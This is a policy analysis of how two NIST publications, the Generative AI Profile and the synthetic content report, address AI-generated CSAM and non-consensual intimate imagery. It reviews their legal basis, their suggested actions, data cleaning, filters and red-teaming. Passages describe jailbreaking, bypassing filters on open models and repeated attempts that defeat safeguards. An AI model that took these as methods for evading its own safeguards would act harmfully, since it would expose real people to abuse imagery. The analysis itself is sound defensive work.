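# How NIST AI 600-1 and NIST AI 100-4 treat synthetic sexual imagery

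## Where did the two documents come from, and what force do they have?

Synthetic sexual imagery is sexual or intimate material that someone has made or altered with software. Today that software is mostly generative AI, which learns patterns from a large body of data and produces new images, video, audio or text resembling it. Policy on the subject relies on two terms. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is imagery that shows a minor in sexually explicit conduct. US federal law makes it a crime to produce, distribute or possess CSAM, which the statute still calls child pornography and defines to include computer-generated pictures that a viewer could not tell from a photograph of a real minor. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is intimate imagery of a real person that someone made or shared without that person's consent, such as a private photograph that a former partner posts online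 or a fake nude that an app produces from a holiday snapshot.

In 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published two documents that cover synthetic sexual imagery among other topics. The first, in July, was *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1), or the Profile. It describes twelve risks of generative AI, including abusive sexual imagery, and suggests steps that organisations can take against each. The second, in November, was *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (AI 100-4), or the synthetic content report. It surveys techniques for labelling, tracing and detecting AI-made material, and has a chapter on preventing CSAM and NCII.

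NIST writes guidance and develops measurements, tests and technical standards, but it has no power to license products or to inspect or fine companies. A developer that ignores both documents breaks no rule by doing so. The documents matter because they set out, under a government agency's name, what a careful organisation might be expected to do.

### Two instructions in one executive order

Two tasks in an executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 led to these documents. Most of the order was a list of tasks for federal agencies, each with a deadline. An executive order binds federal agencies but does not by itself bind private companies.

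*Executive Order 14110* (Biden, 2023, section 4.1(a)(i)(A)) gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to develop a generative AI "companion resource" to NIST's existing AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). NIST released the framework in January 2023 as a voluntary guide for any organisation that designs, builds or uses AI. It divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and accountability. Map covers establishing where and how a system will operate and what could go wrong there. Measure covers testing and tracking the risks identified under Map, and Manage covers deciding which of them to treat first, and how. Each function has categories and subcategories. In NIST's vocabulary, a "profile" applies the framework to one setting or technology, and the Generative AI Profile applies it to generative AI across all sectors.

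The other instruction stands in section 4.5(a). Here Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 240 days to submit a report on existing standards, tools and practices, and on those that might yet emerge, for six matters:

1. authenticating content and tracking its provenance, that is, where it came from and how it changed;
2. labelling synthetic content, for instance with watermarks;
3. detecting synthetic content;
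4. "preventing generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material" or NCII of real individuals;
5. testing the software that serves these purposes;
6. auditing and maintaining synthetic content.

A parenthesis in the fourth item extends it to "intimate digital depictions of the body or body parts of an identifiable individual", so a fake that shows only part of someone's body is covered if a viewer can tell who it is. The limit to "real individuals" seems to apply only to intimate imagery, because the verb "producing" appears again before that term. On that reading, an AI image of a child who does not exist still counts as CSAM for the purposes of the report. NIST distinguishes CSAM from NCII slightly differently in the Profile, where NCII means images of adults.

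Only section 4.5(a) mentions sexual imagery. The request for a companion to the AI RMF does not, and when Biden singled out dangerous capabilities elsewhere in section 4.1, in a task on evaluating AI, his examples were cybersecurity and biosecurity. NIST's staff were free to leave sexual imagery out of the Profile, but they included it. Their stated rule was to cover risks that already had empirical evidence and to set aside speculative ones about future systems. By 2024 there was clearly evidence of the risks of abusive synthetic imagery.

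The wording on CSAM and NCII recurs later in the order, in a part about the government's own use of AI. In section 10.1(b)(viii)(B), Biden told the Director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, to give agencies recommendations on testing generative AI and on safeguards against its producing either kind of material. The parenthesis about body parts is repeated almost word for word. This was the closest the order came to having anyone put such safeguards into practice, but it called only for "recommendations", while elsewhere the same section refers to required minimum practices.

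The order defines "synthetic content" broadly, as information that has been "significantly modified or generated by algorithms, including by AI". Images edited with ordinary photo software can meet this definition. NIST's synthetic content report adopts the definition, with "altered" in place of "modified", but focuses on material that AI systems generate or change in a way that affects how people interpret it. The order's definitions do not include "CSAM" or "NCII".

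### From request to publication

NIST issued a request for information in December 2023, asking companies, researchers and the public for input on its tasks under the order. For the Profile, it also ran a public working group online. The group covered only governance, content provenance, testing before deployment, and incident disclosure, and NIST acknowledges that the Profile's suggested actions mainly address those four topics. So the consultation that shaped the advice on sexual imagery was about generative AI in general.

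On 29 April 2024 NIST posted four drafts for comment, including the synthetic content report and the Profile. It received comments on the synthetic content report until 2 June. Commenters included Adobe, the software trade group BSA and three music industry associations, which filed a joint submission. The associations' interest in synthetic media had little to do with sexual abuse.

The final Profile appeared on 26 July 2024, 270 days after Biden signed the order. The synthetic content report followed on 20 November. NIST's web page on its tasks, *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives both dates.

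The second document's publication date, November 2024, does not show whether the Department of Commerce met its deadline. Biden's order gave the department 240 days, until 26 June 2024, to submit a report to the Director of OMB and the President's national security adviser, but set no date for publishing it. Section 4.5(b) then gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from submission to develop guidance on authentication and detection, with measures for all six matters. If the report was submitted on the last permitted day, that second period ran to late December 2024. NIST calls the November publication its "first synthetic content guidance report", which could describe either the report or the guidance.

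### What the revocation changed

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, he did so through Executive Order 14148, and the revoked order contained more than 100 requirements for agencies.

Three days later Trump signed another order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Section 5 (Federal Register, 2025) instructs three presidential advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that might conflict with a new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. Agency heads were then to suspend, revise or rescind those items, or propose doing so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". Both NIST documents were subject to this review because NIST had written them in response to the revoked order. But the new order names neither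 document, and the review did not in itself withdraw them.

Neither document ever had legal force, but the revocation ended the steps that might have given the synthetic content report some. Under section 4.5 of Biden's order, OMB was to follow the Commerce guidance with instructions to agencies on labelling and authenticating their own content. The council that writes federal purchasing rules was to consider amending them to take account of the guidance, so parts of NIST's advice might have become contract terms for companies that sell AI to the government. If each office had used its full time, OMB's instructions would have been due in June 2025, five months after the order was revoked. The revocation also ended the duty to update the guidance periodically.

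The AI RMF has a firmer legal basis. NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* traces the framework to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, in which Congress directed NIST to develop a framework for mitigating AI risks and to support guidelines for trustworthy AI. No president can revoke a statute by order. The Act arguably also gives NIST enough authority to keep the Profile and the synthetic content report in print or to revise them, though it does not require NIST to do either.

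In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan with many recommendations for NIST. The one most directly relevant to the Profile was to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the AI RMF, the Profile's parent document (AGORA's archive copy, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). That recommendation does not mention sexual imagery. If NIST made the same edit to the Profile, it would probably remove parts of the entries on information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts.

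The plan does address deepfakes (realistic synthetic images, video or audio of real people), but mainly as a problem for the courts. The law firm Paul Hastings summarises the concern as fabricated evidence in judicial proceedings. Under the plan, NIST was to consider turning Guardians of Forensic Evidence, an existing programme for evaluating deepfake detectors, into a formal guideline. That work overlaps with the detection chapters of the synthetic content report but does not change its chapter on CSAM and NCII.

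### Where the documents stood in late 2026

Both documents were still in place in mid-2026. In a June 2026 copy of its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, NIST announces that it is revising version 1.0 of the framework. The page lists the Profile with its original date and gives no notice of a replacement or withdrawal. NIST's catalogue still included the synthetic content report (Chandra, Dunietz and colleagues, 2024) in July 2026.

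Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reports that the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence. This explains why a reader looking for NIST's AI work now lands on its page *Super intelligence* (2017), which was last modified on 30 September 2026 and has a menu that still leads to the AI RMF. In November 2026, NIST also began moving a related publication, AI 100-2, into a new series. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft by Hamin and four co-authors from inside and outside NIST, renumbers it as Special Publication 2400-102 and uses the term "SI systems" throughout its abstract. The draft is open for comment until 18 December. No comparable draft of the Profile or the synthetic content report had surfaced by early December.

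NIST keyed the Profile's suggested actions to the subcategories of AI RMF 1.0, so a new version of the framework would make those references outdated. NIST foresaw revisions when it published the Profile, but it expected new evidence about risks to prompt them.

### Guidance beside binding law

Voluntary guidance can have legal effect when a legislature refers to it in a statute, as Texas did in 2025. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the latest version of the Profile or with another recognised framework. The same statute forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing child pornography or unlawful sexual deepfakes. The Profile remains optional in Texas, but the defence gives companies a reason to keep records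 showing that they followed it.

Congress acted more directly with the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person online without consent. It covers authentic images and "digital forgeries", meaning fakes made with AI or other software that a reasonable person could not tell from the real thing. If the person is an adult, prosecutors must also show, among other things, that the publisher intended or caused harm and that the image is not a matter of public concern. If the person is a minor, they must show that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. The maximum prison term is two years for images of adults and three for images of minors. Threatening to publish such images is also a crime.

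The Act also requires websites and apps that mainly host user posts to set up a procedure through which victims can request the removal of an image. Platforms had one year, until 19 May 2026, to do this. They must take the image down within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces these requirements and can treat a failure to comply as an unfair or deceptive practice, which can lead to civil penalties. The Department of Justice handles the Act's criminal provisions.

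NIST has nothing like these powers, but its guidance is still useful because it applies at an earlier stage than the Act. The criminal offence requires publication or a threat of it, and the removal duty begins with a victim's request. Someone who generates a forged nude of an adult and keeps it commits no offence under the Act. The Act also sets no rules for developers of image models on what to leave out of the training data, which prompts to refuse or how to test a model before release. Federal advice on those choices comes largely from voluntary documents such as NIST's.

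## What does the Generative AI Profile say about sexual imagery?

NIST lists sexual imagery as the eleventh of the Profile's twelve risks, under the name "Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content". The list is alphabetical, so the position doesn't show how serious NIST considers the risk. The entry consists of a one-sentence definition and three paragraphs in section 2.11. After that, the subject comes up mainly in the tables of suggested actions, which cover all twelve risks together over more than thirty pages.

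### What the risk covers

NIST identifies a risk that generative AI makes it easier to produce and access "obscene, degrading, and/or abusive imagery which can cause harm". Its two examples are synthetic child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and nonconsensual intimate images (NCII) of adults. A fake nude of a fifteen-year-old that is not explicit enough to count as CSAM matches neither example, though it would presumably still be abusive imagery.

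The definition of the risk covers only imagery, although its name refers to "content". It therefore excludes a chatbot that plays a child in a sexual conversation without producing an image. Such a chatbot also doesn't fit well under "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content", which covers threats, incitement and encouragement of self-harm or crime.

The Profile does not define "obscene", "degrading" or "abusive". American courts have a test for obscenity, but the Profile does not indicate whether NIST means the word in that sense. "Degrading" could describe a humiliating picture with no sexual element. Because of the "and/or", content has to fit only one of the three adjectives. NIST promised a separate online glossary of generative AI terms, but a company working from the Profile alone has to decide whether this risk covers material such as lawful pornography made with consenting adults.

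The wording on NCII also shifts. The list of risks includes NCII of adults whether or not it breaks a law, but Section 2.11 opens with "illegal" NCII. Read strictly, that would exclude a fake nude made where no statute prohibited it. The difference mattered in July 2024, ten months before the Take It Down Act, when protection depended largely on state law. The broader reading fits the rest of the text better. Two lines after the opening of Section 2.11, NIST notes that such content may be illegal "in some cases", and its main suggested action on the subject refers to "CSAM, NCII or content that violates the law", which suggests that NCII is covered even when it is legal.

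In a footnote, NIST says the twelve risks could be grouped into malfunctions of the model, misuse by humans, and harms to society as a whole. It takes this grouping partly from the UK's International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, and places sexual imagery under misuse. That category fits the case of a man who feeds a colleague's photograph into an undressing app better than the possibility that a model trained on abusive images might produce similar ones for a user who never asked for them. NIST acknowledges that some risks cut across the groups.

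NIST attaches three of the AI RMF's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI to this risk: "Safe", "Privacy Enhanced" and "Fair with Harmful Bias Managed". It gives no reasons, but section 2.11 suggests some: the images injure people, violate their privacy, and affect women and sexual minorities most. The omission of "Secure and Resilient" is odd because NIST attaches that characteristic to violent and hateful content, where it discusses jailbreaking (wording prompts to get around a model's restrictions) and notes that jailbreaking is relevant to sexual content too.

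### Harms and causes in section 2.11

According to the Generative AI Profile, adults whose likeness appears in NCII may suffer a decline in mental health, turn to substance abuse or think about suicide. One of the studies it links to here, by Karasavva and colleagues, dates from 2021, before image generators were in wide use. So the evidence on harm comes at least partly from research on intimate images in general.

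The Generative AI Profile warns that synthetic CSAM can do harm even when it doesn't resemble a real child, because the prevalence of these images can take time and resources away from the search for real victims. An investigator may not know at first that an image shows no real child who needs rescuing.

In Section 2.11, NIST also says that training data may contain CSAM and NCII without the developer's knowledge. It cites a Stanford investigation that found hundreds of known CSAM images in widely used datasets. Cleaning the data would not solve the problem because increasingly capable models can produce both kinds of imagery even when trained on "clean" data.

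At the end of the section, NIST says that websites, apps and custom-built models for making NCII have moved from niche forums to "mainstream, automated, and scaled online businesses", and links to a 2023 report by the research firm Graphika. Voluntary guidance does little about this trade, because a business that sells fake nudes has no reason to adopt advice on how to prevent them.

### The fourteen tagged actions

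Every suggested action has an identifier. GV-1.4-001, for example, is the first action under Govern 1.4, a subcategory of the AI RMF about setting up risk management through transparent policies. The prefixes MP, MS and MG stand for Map, Measure and Manage. NIST tags each action with the risks it addresses, and below each table it lists the kinds of work involved, such as AI development or procurement. It does not expect every organisation to take every action. The tags do not always match the twelve risks; one action is tagged "Civil Rights violations".

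The tables in the final version contain 212 actions: 58 under Govern, 39 under Map, 72 under Measure and 43 under Manage. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* (2024) gives the total as "just over 200", and Cleary Gottlieb's *NIST's New Generative AI Profile* (2024) gives it as more than 200. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) gives over 400, probably from the April draft, which had more than 400 actions according to Hogan Lovells' *US National Institute of Standards and Technology Issues Draft Guidance* (2024).

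Fourteen of the 212 actions, about one in fifteen, carry the tag for obscene, degrading or abusive content. Thirty-one carry the tag for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and four carry the one for environmental impacts.

| Action | Suggested step, in brief | Names CSAM or NCII? |
|---|---|---|
| GV-1.3-001 | Consider obscene or offensive output, among many other factors, when setting risk tiers | No |
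| GV-1.3-004 | Ask stakeholder communities which uses are unacceptable | No |
| GV-1.4-001 | Establish policies and mechanisms to prevent the generation of CSAM, NCII or unlawful content | Both |
| GV-1.4-002 | Establish transparent acceptable use policies that address illegal uses | No |
| GV-4.2-001 | Establish terms of use and terms of service | No |
| MP-1.1-004 | Document foreseeable illegal uses that exceed the organisation's risk tolerance | No |
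| MP-4.1-004 | Document policies for curating training data, as far as possible | No |
| MP-5.1-002 | Rank harms such as misinformation and deepfakes, and judge how well provenance tools address them | NCII |
| MS-1.1-005 | Evaluate new methods of measuring generative AI risks | No |
| MS-2.6-001 | Assess harm to workers exposed to sexually explicit, offensive or violent material | No |
| MS-2.6-002 | Assess training data for obscenity, bias, privacy violations and other problems | No |
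| MG-2.2-001 | Compare outputs with the organisation's risk tolerance, guidelines and principles | No |
| MG-2.2-005 | Analyse outputs for harmful content, including NCII | NCII |
| MG-3.2-005 | Implement filters against harmful or illegal content, including CSAM and NCII | Both |

Most of these steps produce a policy, a record or an assessment. Only GV-1.4-001 and MG-3.2-005 call for measures that would block an image, and they are the only actions in the Profile that mention CSAM. The filters in MG-3.2-005 can follow fixed rules or use a second model to flag suspect prompts and outputs.

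### Relevant actions without the tag

A company that searched the tables for the sexual imagery tag would miss several steps that bear on the subject, the most important of which is red-teaming. In MS-2.7-007, NIST suggests red-teaming to test whether a system can help with malicious code or phishing and whether it withstands technical attacks. NIST tags that action for information security, bias and dangerous content. Ten other actions mention red-teaming, and none has the sexual imagery tag either.

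NIST also does not tag this risk in its suggestions to set minimum thresholds for approving a launch (GV-1.3-002) or to plan for halting a system that poses unacceptable risk (GV-1.3-007). MG-4.2-002, on responding when a system generates "inappropriate or harmful content", would seem to cover a fake nude, but it is tagged only for dangerous content and for the way people interact with AI systems.

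The Generative AI Profile has a substantive gap in its suggested actions on training data. In MG-3.1-004, NIST suggests reviewing the data for weapons information and intellectual property and removing such material where appropriate. That action does not mention CSAM, although section 2.11 names it as a contaminant. In MS-2.6-002, NIST suggests that developers assess their data for obscenity, but none of the 14 tagged actions includes removing what they find.

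NIST explains that its working group kept to four themes, which may be why the advice on cleaning datasets is thin. The four themes do not explain the missing tags, because they included testing and incidents, and NIST wrote actions on both. Actions without a tag can still be relevant, and NIST also encourages organisations to apply the general advice in the AI RMF. But a company with limited time may well use the tags to find the actions it needs.

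Developers could also consult a first draft of guidelines on the misuse of foundation models, the large models that other products build on. NIST's AI Safety Institute published the draft on the day NIST released the Profile. In its announcement, NIST lists biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the generation of CSAM and NCII among the harms that the draft's seven approaches could help prevent.

### An image editor that follows the advice

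Suppose a company is about to launch an app that alters uploaded photographs according to typed instructions, such as "put her in a red coat." The company built the app on another developer's model and decides to follow all 14 tagged actions.

A company following the Generative AI Profile would consider obscene output when rating its app's risk and ask outside groups, perhaps including victims' organisations, which uses are unacceptable. Its terms of service would ban illegal uses, and its internal policy would prohibit CSAM and NCII. It would record that some users will foreseeably try to digitally undress the people in their photographs. It would also document how the training data was chosen, as far as the model's developer is willing to disclose this. In assessing provenance tools, it might conclude that labelling an image as fake does little to help the woman shown in it.

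The company would next check the training data, look at new ways to measure the risk, and care for staff who have to review explicit material. Finally, it would filter prompts and outputs and compare what the app produces with the company's rules.

Consent would still be a problem because the company cannot tell from a photograph whether the person in it agreed to the edit, so it cannot reliably distinguish NCII from a picture that someone wanted. It could refuse all nudity, which would be simple but would frustrate artists and people editing pictures of themselves, or it could allow some nudity and accept mistakes. It would also have to decide whether swapping a dress for a bikini makes an image intimate.

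NIST gives no figure for how often the filter may fail. Even in MP-1.1-004, on foreseeable illegal uses, the test is whether a use exceeds the risk tolerance that the organisation sets for itself.

The company would also have to make decisions in the areas without tags. It would have to choose whether to red-team the app before launch, and work out with lawyers how to test for CSAM when producing it is a crime. It would need to decide what evidence of abuse would make it withdraw the editing feature, and who responds to a person who finds a fake image of herself. A company could truthfully report that it had followed all 14 actions whether its filter was weak or strong.

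### The defence in Texas law

Such a report might have some value in court. Davis Wright Tremaine suggested in 2024 that companies that adopt the Profile's practices may be able to rely on them as a defence against negligence claims. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (Texas Legislature, *H.B. No. 149*) has provided a narrow defence since 1 January 2026.

Section 552.105(e) bars a court from finding a defendant liable if the defendant discovers a violation through feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred, testing such as red-teaming, following state agency guidelines, or an internal review. Only the internal review provision requires substantial compliance with the Profile or a similar framework.

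Law firms' summaries are looser. Morgan Lewis' *Texas Joins the Emerging Landscape of State Level AI Governance* (2025) lists compliance with the AI RMF as a safe harbour in its own right. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) keeps the link to internal review but gives the AI RMF, not the Profile, as the example. Under the Act's wording, this clause does not protect a company that follows the Profile but never discovers its own violation. The Act also does not define substantial compliance, so it is hard to say how many of the Profile's 212 optional actions would be enough.

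The defence will seldom matter for sexual imagery. The ban in section 552.057 on systems for making such material requires "sole intent", and the company with the image editor has other purposes, so it would not violate the ban. A separate clause also protects the company when another person uses its system in a prohibited way. The maker of an app that exists only to produce unlawful nudes of real people would violate the ban, but it could hardly claim that it discovered the violation through an internal review, since it already knew its intent, or that it complied with guidance on preventing NCII.

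The defence might help chatbot companies more. Section 552.057 also prohibits intentionally developing or distributing a system that holds sexual text conversations while imitating a child, and the Texas Legislature did not require sole intent for this prohibition. But NIST left text out of its definition of the risk, so a company could rely on its compliance with a document that contains almost nothing about the prohibited conduct.

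Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, after giving the company 60 days to fix the violation. Violations that remain carry penalties of $10,000 to $200,000 each, with up to $40,000 a day for one that continues. The defence applies only to these civil cases, not to prosecutions under the state's criminal law on sexual deepfakes. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 449* widened that law from videos to visual depictions in general. The criminal provision, reproduced in FindLaw's *Unlawful Production or Distribution of Certain Sexually Explicit Media*, refers to removing prohibited fake media from a dataset before training on it. None of NIST's 14 tagged actions includes this step.

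## Which safeguards does AI 100-4 describe for preventing such images, and do they work?

Section 5 of AI 100-4 describes four safeguards that act before an image leaves the system. The first is removing abusive images from training data, a step missing from the tagged actions in AI 600-1. The others are filters on what users ask for, filters on what the model produces, and red-teaming, which is structured testing to find a system's flaws. NIST presents all four as options and sets no minimum performance for them. It also warns that tools for classifying images may work best on obvious nudity.

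### Cleaning the training data

Image generators learn from huge collections of captioned pictures, usually gathered from the web. According to NIST, a model is more likely to be able to produce CSAM or NCII if its training data contained such images. A developer can train a classifier (a model that sorts content into categories) on vetted examples of abusive and other explicit pictures. After measuring how often its flags are right and how much it misses, the developer can run it over the whole dataset. The developer can also drop everything from websites known to host such material. A stricter option is to train only on vetted sources, such as licensed stock photographs, but this may be expensive and may not supply enough data for larger models.

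Training a classifier on CSAM raises a legal problem because it requires someone to hold the material. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, sets out who may do so under US law. Reporting hotlines and law enforcement may hold CSAM and train on it, but AI companies may not, except in a few narrow cases. Companies can obtain hashes, short codes computed from files, which let software recognise a known image without storing it but don't help with images that no hotline has seen.

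NIST accepts that no practical classifier will be free of error. A strict filter removes harmless images and can make the model worse at ordinary tasks, while a lenient one misses abusive images. Human reviewers also make mistakes. NIST cites a study in which most adults saw Black girls aged 5 to 14 as more adult-like than white girls of the same age. A classifier trained on labels from reviewers with this bias could reproduce it.

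### The LAION-5B investigation

NIST cites LAION-5B as an example of inadequate filtering. The nonprofit LAION compiled this index of more than five billion captioned links to images on the public web, and tried to filter out illegal material before releasing it. Developers trained the popular Stable Diffusion image generators on parts of the index.

In December 2023, Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* reported many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in the LAION-5B dataset. Thiel, who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, combined four methods. PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool, matched images to known CSAM even after small changes, and a second kind of hash found exact copies. Nearest-neighbour searches looked for entries similar to those already found, and classifiers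 flagged further candidates. The researchers did not view abuse content, according to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. They reported matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US hotline, and its Canadian counterpart confirmed them where possible.

404 Media reports 3,226 suspected images, of which outside parties validated 1,008. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) says that the investigators examined more than 32 million entries, well under one per cent of the index, and thought even this count was probably "a significant undercount".

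LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, the following August. LAION (2024) says it compared hashes of the indexed images and links with about 16 million hashes from British and Canadian child-protection organisations and about 3,100 from Thiel. It removed 2,236 matching links, including Thiel's 1,008, without opening any of them. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. But the bound applies only to material those organisations already knew about, and LAION's hashes matched only exact copies. An altered copy or an unreported image could still be in the index, so the investigators may also be right about an undercount.

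LAION complained that it learned of the findings from the press a day before publication, which delayed the takedown. But it agreed with the central finding and concluded that current filters alone are "not reliable enough" to keep CSAM out of datasets collected from the web. It advises developers to use hash lists from expert organisations as well.

Cleaning an index does not change the models already trained on it. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) reports that not all developers screened their training data for CSAM, and that many older models trained on unscreened data were still easy to obtain.

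Kale and colleagues cite more than 440,000 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2025, which they describe as concerning AI-generated material. They don't break the figure down by how the material was found, so readers can't tell how many reports came from developers scanning their training data for CSAM. The figure is also not a count of abusive images that people made with AI.

### Combining concepts learned separately

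The LAION-5B investigation showed that some image generators had trained on real child abuse images. Anti-abuse researchers had previously thought that generators produced CSAM only by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from harmless photographs of children, Fortune (2023) reported. Removing the abuse images from training data does not prevent this combining, which NIST calls compositional generation. A model can put two concepts into one picture even if no training image contained both. The same ability could produce a fake nude of an adult who appears only fully clothed in the training data.

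Kale and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a harmless example. They trained models on pictures of blonde people and separate pictures of people wearing glasses. With enough training data, the models produced blonde people wearing glasses, although no training picture showed both.

Thorn's *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*, a comment to NIST, asks developers to keep all depictions of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. The comment drew on a working group of AI companies that Thorn had organised with the nonprofit All Tech Is Human. NIST explains the danger of combining the two kinds of material but does not recommend separating them. It points to the difficulty of setting rules for such a filter, for example on how to classify a picture of a toddler in a bathing suit.

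Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a developer removes pictures of children from training data, in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They first compared more than 20 automated ways of finding them. The best found 94 per cent, which would leave millions in a dataset of billions. They then trained models on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public datasets and asked people to judge the results. Because generating CSAM would have been illegal, they used a child wearing glasses as a stand-in.

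Creţu and colleagues measure safety by the number of attempts a user needs to produce such an image. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. A safeguard that stops 99 in 100 attempts therefore has about a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts. In the experiment, filtering added only a few attempts, and the children in the resulting images looked older. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives limited protection to models that a company keeps on its own servers, and that even a perfect filter gives none to open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further.

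Filtering also had side effects, as NIST had warned it might. On one dataset the filtered model was worse at generating playgrounds, and on both datasets the mothers in its images looked older. Creţu and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which developers removed all people from the training data. The resulting model produced no people, which would be safe but of little use to most customers.

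Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff are more hopeful, citing research showing that careful selection of training data can prevent unwanted abilities and make a model harder to tamper with later. But that research was on language models, so it may not carry over to image generators. The glasses experiment is also limited, because CSAM is more complex than an image of a child wearing glasses, and a model's ability to produce one may not match its ability to produce the other. Current evidence supports cleaning training data, but not relying on it as the only safeguard.

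### Filtering prompts and outputs

A company that runs a model on its own servers can also check each request. The simplest input filter is a list of forbidden words. A classifier is more flexible because it analyzes the whole prompt, or an uploaded picture, and can rate how serious the content is. NIST adds that developers could try showing warning messages to people who look for CSAM, as search engines already do.

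Word lists are rigid, and many terms have both innocent and harmful meanings. Classifiers depend on examples that people have labelled, and people disagree about what counts as abusive. The company also has to decide how confident the classifier must be before it blocks something, and update both kinds of filter as patterns of abuse change.

An output filter checks the finished picture before the user sees it, so it can catch an abusive image that came from an ordinary-looking request. The Profile recommends this general kind of filter in MG-3.2-005, but the synthetic content report gives little evidence about how well such filters perform. NIST notes that public information on how developers train output filters and what they block is limited. This had not improved much by 2026. According to Kale and colleagues, most organisations have no access to CSAM for building an accurate classifier,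 and those with access have no public benchmark for comparing results.

Filters on a company's servers also can't block images that people make by running open-source models on their own computers. Kale and colleagues report that most AI-generated abusive material comes from open-source models. NIST acknowledges that open-source packages include input filters less often than hosted services do, and that users can bypass the filters that are included more easily.

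### Why consent is hard to filter

Whether an image is CSAM depends on the age of the person shown and on whether the conduct is sexually explicit. Both can be hard to judge but are at least partly visible. Whether an image is NCII depends on consent, which NIST says is "not typically evident or decipherable from the image itself", so a classifier that recognises nudity cannot detect whether the person consented. NIST expects word lists to be less useful against NCII for the same reason.

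Like the maker of the image editor, companies must therefore either refuse all nudity or accept some mistakes. NIST does not say which they should choose.

The harm from too little filtering became clear in January 2026, when NCII and CSAM spread through the image-editing feature of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI offers on the social network X. Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) lists the reactions. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and India demanded an immediate audit. The European Union opened formal proceedings against X, and the British regulator Ofcom began an investigation. American officials condemned the images, but no US regulatory agency had responded officially by the time of the roundup. The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, and sent it to the House. A class action accused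 xAI of negligence.

These reactions do not establish whether xAI's filters failed or the company chose to allow too much. A failure would be evidence about the limits of filtering, whereas a permissive setting would be a business decision, which NIST leaves to each organisation's risk tolerance.

### Red-teaming for illegal images

Red-teaming could reveal such weaknesses before launch. NIST suggests that, at a minimum, developers can check how a system responds to requests known from past attempts at abuse, then change the system so that those requests no longer work. They can also pair the testers with a "blue team" that builds defences. NIST says red-teaming favours known weaknesses and may be too expensive for small developers. Developers also still have to repair the faults they find, which may require changes to the training data or other parts of the system.

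Testing for CSAM is also legally risky, because a successful test may produce an illegal image. NIST states that companies had "no legal immunity" for this work. Testing for NCII of adults carries less risk under federal law, since the Take It Down Act does not punish creation alone.

Thorn suggested an indirect test. Developers can check separately whether a model produces adult sexual content and whether it produces realistic children, and then assess how well it combines other concepts. If it does all three well, they should suspect that it can produce CSAM. NIST includes this idea and, like Thorn, cautions that its reliability still needs research. Kale and colleagues found that developers report either using such stand-ins or avoiding the tests altogether.

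Thorn also described how testers could avoid creating a viewable picture by connecting the generator directly to a CSAM classifier and receiving only a score. NIST does not mention this option in section 5. The table compares Thorn's main requests on prevention with that section.

| Thorn's request | Treatment in section 5 |
|---|---|
| Avoid sites known for CSAM, and scan training data for it | Included |
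| Keep children out of datasets with adult sexual content | Risk explained, separation not recommended |
| Scan prompts and outputs | Included |
| Red-team throughout development | Included, with the legal risk |
| Test component abilities separately | Included as a possible approach |
| Assess models before hosting them | Automated assessment listed as a research need |
| Remove models built to produce CSAM from platforms | Shared databases of such models listed as a research need |
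| Remove "nudifying" services for images of children from search results | Not included |

AI 100-4 includes most of Thorn's technical advice to developers, but little of what Thorn asked of model-hosting sites and search engines. Biden's order may partly explain this, since it asked for ways to prevent AI from producing the images. NIST also wrote a survey rather than instructions like Thorn's, so a company could read it and still not know whether it should follow Thorn's separation rule.

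### Legal permission to test

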